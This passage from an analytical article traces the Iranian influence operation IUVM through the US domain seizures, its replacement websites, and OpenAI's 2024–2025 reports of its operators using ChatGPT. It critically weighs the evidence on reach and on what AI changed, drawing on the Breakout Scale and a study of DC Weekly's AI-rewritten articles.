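The objections grew in June 2021, when the United States seized 33 websites it attributed to the Islamic Radio and Television Union and three belonging to an Iraqi militia. OFAC had sanctioned the union in the same notice as IUVM, on the same ground. Iran called the seizures "unlawful", and its foreign ministry spokesman, Saeed Khatibzadeh, accused the United States of trying to silence independent voices. In The Intercept's *U.S. Website Seizures Targeting Iran Cast Wide Net* (2021), Omid Memarian, a former Iranian journalist, pointed to Iran's own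 long history of banning newspapers and jamming satellite channels. He also thought that American use of the same tactics helped Iran's hardliners.

David Greene, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that willing readers in the United States have a right to receive foreign material. He also argued that website owners should get notice and a chance to correct a violation or contest the claim.

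The 2021 list shows why notice matters. It included LuaLua TV, a channel run by Bahraini exiles in London, which denied any tie to the broadcasting union. It also included al-Anwar TV, which was linked to a cleric at odds with Iran's government. The Committee to Protect Journalists (2021) counted at least ten seized outlets whose connection to Iran or the militia was not immediately clear.

IUVM's own statute placed it in Tehran, so mistaken identity is a weak objection in its case. Greene's complaint about procedure applies better, because for the second seizure Stewart asked the court to keep his affidavit secret and to let the registries redirect the domains before any forfeiture proceedings finished.

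The United States replied that Iran could speak if it identified itself. Anderson said that to be heard through American facilities, Iran "must reveal its true colors". Stewart added that the foreign-agent law does not require anyone to alter what they publish, only to tell readers who is behind it.

But this applies only to the eight domains seized under that law. IUVM lost its domains under sanctions law, which barred an IRGC organisation from buying a .com address without a licence even if every page named the IRGC. Stewart defended the sanctions as "content-neutral", meaning that they ban services to certain organisations whatever those organisations say. According to the National Security Archive (2021), a research institute in Washington, critics objected to this neutrality because the 2021 seizures were based on connections to sanctioned groups, not on whether a site had published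 disinformation.

### Replacement addresses

The operators of a seized website can reopen it if they can get another address. After losing presstv.com in 2021, Press TV sent its readers to presstv.ir, which PBS reported was unaffected. Addresses ending in .ir are registered in Iran, where American court orders can't be enforced, but people can open them from anywhere. Other seized outlets also moved to new addresses, and The Soufan Center, a security research organisation, expected the 2021 seizures to have little effect.

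The 2020 seizures did not cover every IUVM address. Neither list of seized domains includes iuvmnews.com, which DFRLab had recorded in 2018, or iuvmarchive.com, where Graphika found IUVM's cartoons in 2020. IUVM Press later returned at iuvmpress.co.

When a website moves to a new domain, old links and bookmarks stop working and search engines have to find the new site. Press TV could announce its move to an audience that knew its name, but many of IUVM's readers had seen its articles only on other websites. The FBI had seized many of those websites too, so IUVM needed new outlets as well as a new domain. Refilling its own site was easier, since it could keep copying articles from Iranian state media.

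## ChatGPT use reported in 2024 and 2025

By spring 2024 the people who ran iuvmpress.co were also using language models from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, to help produce the site's content. The evidence is in OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), which describes five operations that the company had disrupted in the previous three months: two from Russia and one each from China, Israel and Iran. The Iranian operation was IUVM, and OpenAI banned "a small number of accounts linked to people associated with" the group. It did not explain how it had identified those people, and "associated with" could cover an employee or an outside contractor.

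### Drafts, headlines and tags

The operators typically used a model to write or correct a long text in English or French the day before publishing it as an article. They also used it for headlines. They added tags, the keywords a website attaches to an article, immediately before publication, and OpenAI thought the process was probably automated. On one article, the first two tags contained the model's reply to the operator. Models often introduce a list with a sentence, and a script that splits the reply and posts every piece would turn that sentence into tags. OpenAI said poor proofreading could also explain the error. It wrote in the report that this happened "sometimes", but showed only one example.

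The tags appeared on a public website, so outsiders could check them. The rest of the finding depends on account records that only OpenAI can see.

OpenAI described the work on the articles in two ways. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), a summary of the report, uses the phrase "generate and translate", while the case study uses "generate and proofread". The web version of the case study, OpenAI's *IUVM* (2024), has "translate" in the subtitle and "proofread" in the text. The operators may well have done both. Translation would mean that an article already existed in another language, perhaps as a story from Iranian state media, and that the model only added a step to the network's old practice of copying, whereas proofreading would mean that someone had written their own draft in English or French. "Generate" is also unclear, since it could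 mean anything from writing an article from a one-line request to rewriting a story that the operator had pasted in. OpenAI did not publish the requests, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of IUVM's AI-assisted output was new.

The models gave IUVM Press text of its own but did not help it publish faster. In 2018 it had often reposted Press TV's stories within two hours, whereas the AI-assisted articles took about a day. DFRLab's method of tracing copies by their wording does not work on newly written text. A new article also has no Press TV credit to remove, so any deception about it concerns who commissioned it.

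IUVM's articles still attacked the United States and Israel and praised Iran, the Palestinians and the "Axis of Resistance", Iran's alliance of armed groups and friendly governments. IUVM still needed other people to spread them. It probably also kept copying material, since OpenAI found that none of the five operations relied on AI alone. OpenAI did not estimate how much of the text on IUVM's site was AI-generated.

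### Why OpenAI put IUVM in Category 2

OpenAI rated the five operations on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, who wrote OpenAI's May 2024 report, devised the scale in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. *The Breakout Scale* proposed comparing operations by how far their material visibly spreads, because researchers rarely know what an operation is trying to achieve.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
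|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several social media platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media have amplified it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people have amplified it |
| 6 | It has led to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

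IUVM was in Category 2 because it posted on several platforms without attracting a significant audience on any of them. On 23 May 2024, its accounts had 10 followers or subscribers on TikTok, 76 on VKontakte and 274 on Odnoklassniki. The total was at most 360, compared with just under 5,000 for the accounts Graphika studied in 2020. VKontakte and Odnoklassniki are Russian social networks, where articles in English and French are unlikely to find readers. OpenAI attributed IUVM's reduced presence to the social media takedowns and the 2020 domain seizures.

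A low rating describes what an operation has achieved so far, and a single incident can raise it. The AWDnews site had a small audience, but its hoax would have reached at least Category 5 because Pakistan's defence minister repeated it. OpenAI similarly warned in 2024 that the five operations it had described could move to higher categories if the media, influencers or politicians unwittingly amplified them.

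More generally, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral, but not those that can succeed without wide exposure. Its example is a service that used fake personas to promote clients' political messages, which Anthropic, another AI company, reported in April 2025. IUVM fits the scale imperfectly for a different reason. It supplied material to other sites, so it could reach readers who never followed an IUVM account. Rating it fully would require finding out which other sites republished the articles from 2024, and OpenAI reported no such search.

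### Low reach and the effect of AI

OpenAI concluded that the five campaigns "do not appear to have meaningfully increased their audience engagement or reach" by using its services. The evidence on IUVM supports only the narrower claim that its social media following was tiny. Determining whether AI made a difference would require follower counts from before and after the operators started using it, but the available counts come from a single day.

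OpenAI also gave no visitor numbers for iuvmpress.co, the website where the articles appeared. It could not see what the same people did with other companies' models, and it acknowledged that it does not always know how people distribute what its products generate. The company also had an interest in finding that its products had done little harm, although anyone could have checked the follower counts.

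AI may also have helped IUVM in ways unrelated to audience size. OpenAI distinguished "effort" from "effect". An operation can produce more text, or text with fewer mistakes, and still have no readers. For example, a model could have let IUVM publish in French without a fluent French writer, which would save money or staff but would not show up in follower counts.

### What AI changed at DC Weekly

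The before-and-after comparison missing for IUVM is available for DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it worked much as IUVM Press had, copying other sites' articles word for word and sometimes replacing the source's name with its own. On 20 September the wording became original, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere. One article from that day included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 model had generated the text.

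Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, used that date to divide DC Weekly's output into two periods. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, before the BBC exposed the site that December. After adopting AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during a busier period earlier in the year. They chose that period for comparison because the site had slowed down in the two months before it adopted AI, and using those months would have made the increase look larger.

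Wack and colleagues also found a wider range of subjects. They used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. They then calculated each article's entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of each topic. An article about only one topic scores zero, and the score rises as the content is spread more evenly across topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though the researchers call it "almost twice" the earlier figure. Because the scores are for individual articles, the increase shows that articles mixed more topics, not necessarily that the site covered more of them. The change in sources is better evidence that the site became broader. DC Weekly had relied on a few highly partisan outlets, but with AI it could rewrite Fox News stories in the tone it wanted and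 translate Russian state media.

To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed American adults ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period in an online survey, and analysed 880 responses. Articles from both periods substantially increased readers' agreement with their main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and people found the website about equally credible in both cases. These results make a large loss of quality unlikely, though they do not prove that the two sets were equally good. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier experiment in which GPT-3 also wrote persuasive propaganda. With human editing, and under some conditions, its text was as persuasive as the original propaganda.

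Two limits of the study matter for IUVM. Wack and colleagues could not rule out that DC Weekly's operators had changed something else at the same time, such as their staff. They also measured how much the site published and how survey participants reacted, but not how many people read it. Some DC Weekly stories did reach a large audience, including a false one about the Ukrainian president buying luxury yachts, which members of Congress repeated. But the operators had crafted those stories individually. The researchers think the mass of rewritten news served mainly to make the site look genuine.

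AI could likewise have kept iuvmpress.co supplied with new articles that were harder to trace. Nobody has published a count of IUVM's articles before and after it began using the models, so there is no evidence that its output grew. A fuller website would also have helped IUVM less than it helped DC Weekly, which belonged to a network that spread its stories through social media and outlets in several countries. By 2024, IUVM had lost many of the sites that used to republish its work.

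### The account that wrote for two operations

In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned five more accounts, this time specifying that they were ChatGPT accounts. They had produced a small number of articles and tweets for IUVM and for STORM-2035, Microsoft's name for another Iranian influence operation that runs websites posing as news outlets. Researchers had treated IUVM and STORM-2035 as separate operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* had described earlier STORM-2035 activity in August 2024, when five of its websites posed as progressive or conservative outlets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) gives the following division of work.

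| ChatGPT accounts | Material | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| One | Long articles | al-sarira.com (STORM-2035) |
| Two | Tweets | al-Sarira's account on X and two other X accounts |
| One | A few articles in Spanish | lalinearoja.net (STORM-2035) |
| One | Occasional texts in French, and articles in English | critiquepolitique.com (STORM-2035) for the French, iuvmpress.co for the English |

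The link between the operations therefore depends on one account. Its user also seems to have reworded the model's articles before publishing them. OpenAI used its own models to compare the generated and published texts, and they rated the published version as very probably a rewrite. OpenAI suggested that the user might have done this to avoid detection. This is plausible, since a company searching the web for its models' output will find an exact match more easily than a paraphrase. Ordinary editing is another possible reason. OpenAI did not specify which site's articles it had compared or how similar they were, and two articles based on the same Press TV story would also resemble each other. If operators routinely reword their texts, OpenAI's reports will omit some of what they publish.

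The users of some of the five accounts rarely worked on propaganda and more often asked for help with materials for teaching English and Spanish as foreign languages. OpenAI thought this notable because a December 2021 Meta report had connected earlier Iranian activity to people who had taught English.

OpenAI raised the possibility of a "nexus of cooperation" in which one operator works for networks that look distinct. The most likely explanation is a freelancer or small contractor, because the volume was low and the account wrote in a different language for each site. The teaching requests also suggest that at least some of the users had other work, but this is only indirect support because OpenAI did not say whether the account that wrote for both sites made any of those requests.

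The account may also have had more than one user. In the same report, OpenAI suspected that several operators in a Chinese operation shared an account. Two people sharing a login would suggest a common office or employer rather than a single freelancer.

A common command would also explain the overlap, and the US Treasury had already said that IUVM was under the Qods Force. But if one organisation ran both operations, more signs of it would probably have appeared, such as shared registration records or the same articles on both groups of sites. OpenAI called the overlap "small and isolated" and knew of no earlier public report connecting critiquepolitique.com with iuvmpress.co. The lack of an earlier report is only weak evidence against a common command, since few people may have looked for a connection.

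IUVM Press could also have copied texts that were not written for IUVM. The timing of the tags largely rules this out for the 2024 accounts, whose users were preparing pages for the site just before publication. OpenAI reported nothing similar for the 2025 account, though it may have seen unpublished requests that settled the question.

OpenAI put this activity at the low end of Category 2. On 16 January 2025, al-Sarira's X account had 157 followers and followed 895 accounts. Its tweets seldom drew more than a few reactions. The report included no new audience figures for IUVM.

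### IUVM since February 2025

The February 2025 report appears to be the latest public evidence of IUVM's activity, though reports on other Iranian operations have continued. According to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025), STORM-2035 was active again by June. Its operators prompted ChatGPT in Persian and posted short comments on X while posing as residents of the countries they targeted.

The war that began in February 2026 brought more attention to Iranian propaganda, but apparently no new findings about IUVM. Tuquero (2026), who surveyed Iran's influence operations for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that March, described fake news websites, hacking and AI-generated war pictures without mentioning the group. She reported that Meta had removed 294 Instagram accounts from an operation linked to Iran. Researchers at Clemson University found another network of at least 61 accounts that they tied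 to the IRGC. The network had produced 59,403 original posts on X, according to The Jerusalem Post, and had switched from posting about British and American disputes to posting about the war.

IUVM may still be operating despite this silence. An operation with 360 followers could continue for a long time without anyone writing about it, or its staff could be working under other names. Fewer people are also looking, since the Trump administration has shut down the FBI and State Department units that tracked foreign influence. The security research company Recorded Future (2026) noted that Iran's internet blackouts had left significant gaps in what outsiders know about the country's use of AI during the war.

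In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", that had distributed its content more successfully. Its operators invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to edit their articles and write to editors. More than a dozen publications ran nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026, according to Miller's *Iran-Based Influence Network Used AI to Impersonate Western Journalists* (2026). Mina's *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026) describes one of the invented journalists, Ervin B. Hoskins, who appeared in a small Florida newspaper and on Daily Kos, an American political site.

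Like IUVM's accounts, the operation's social media comments attracted little engagement. But the publications already had readers, and some of them promoted the articles. Middle East Monitor shared one on a Facebook page with more than two million followers.
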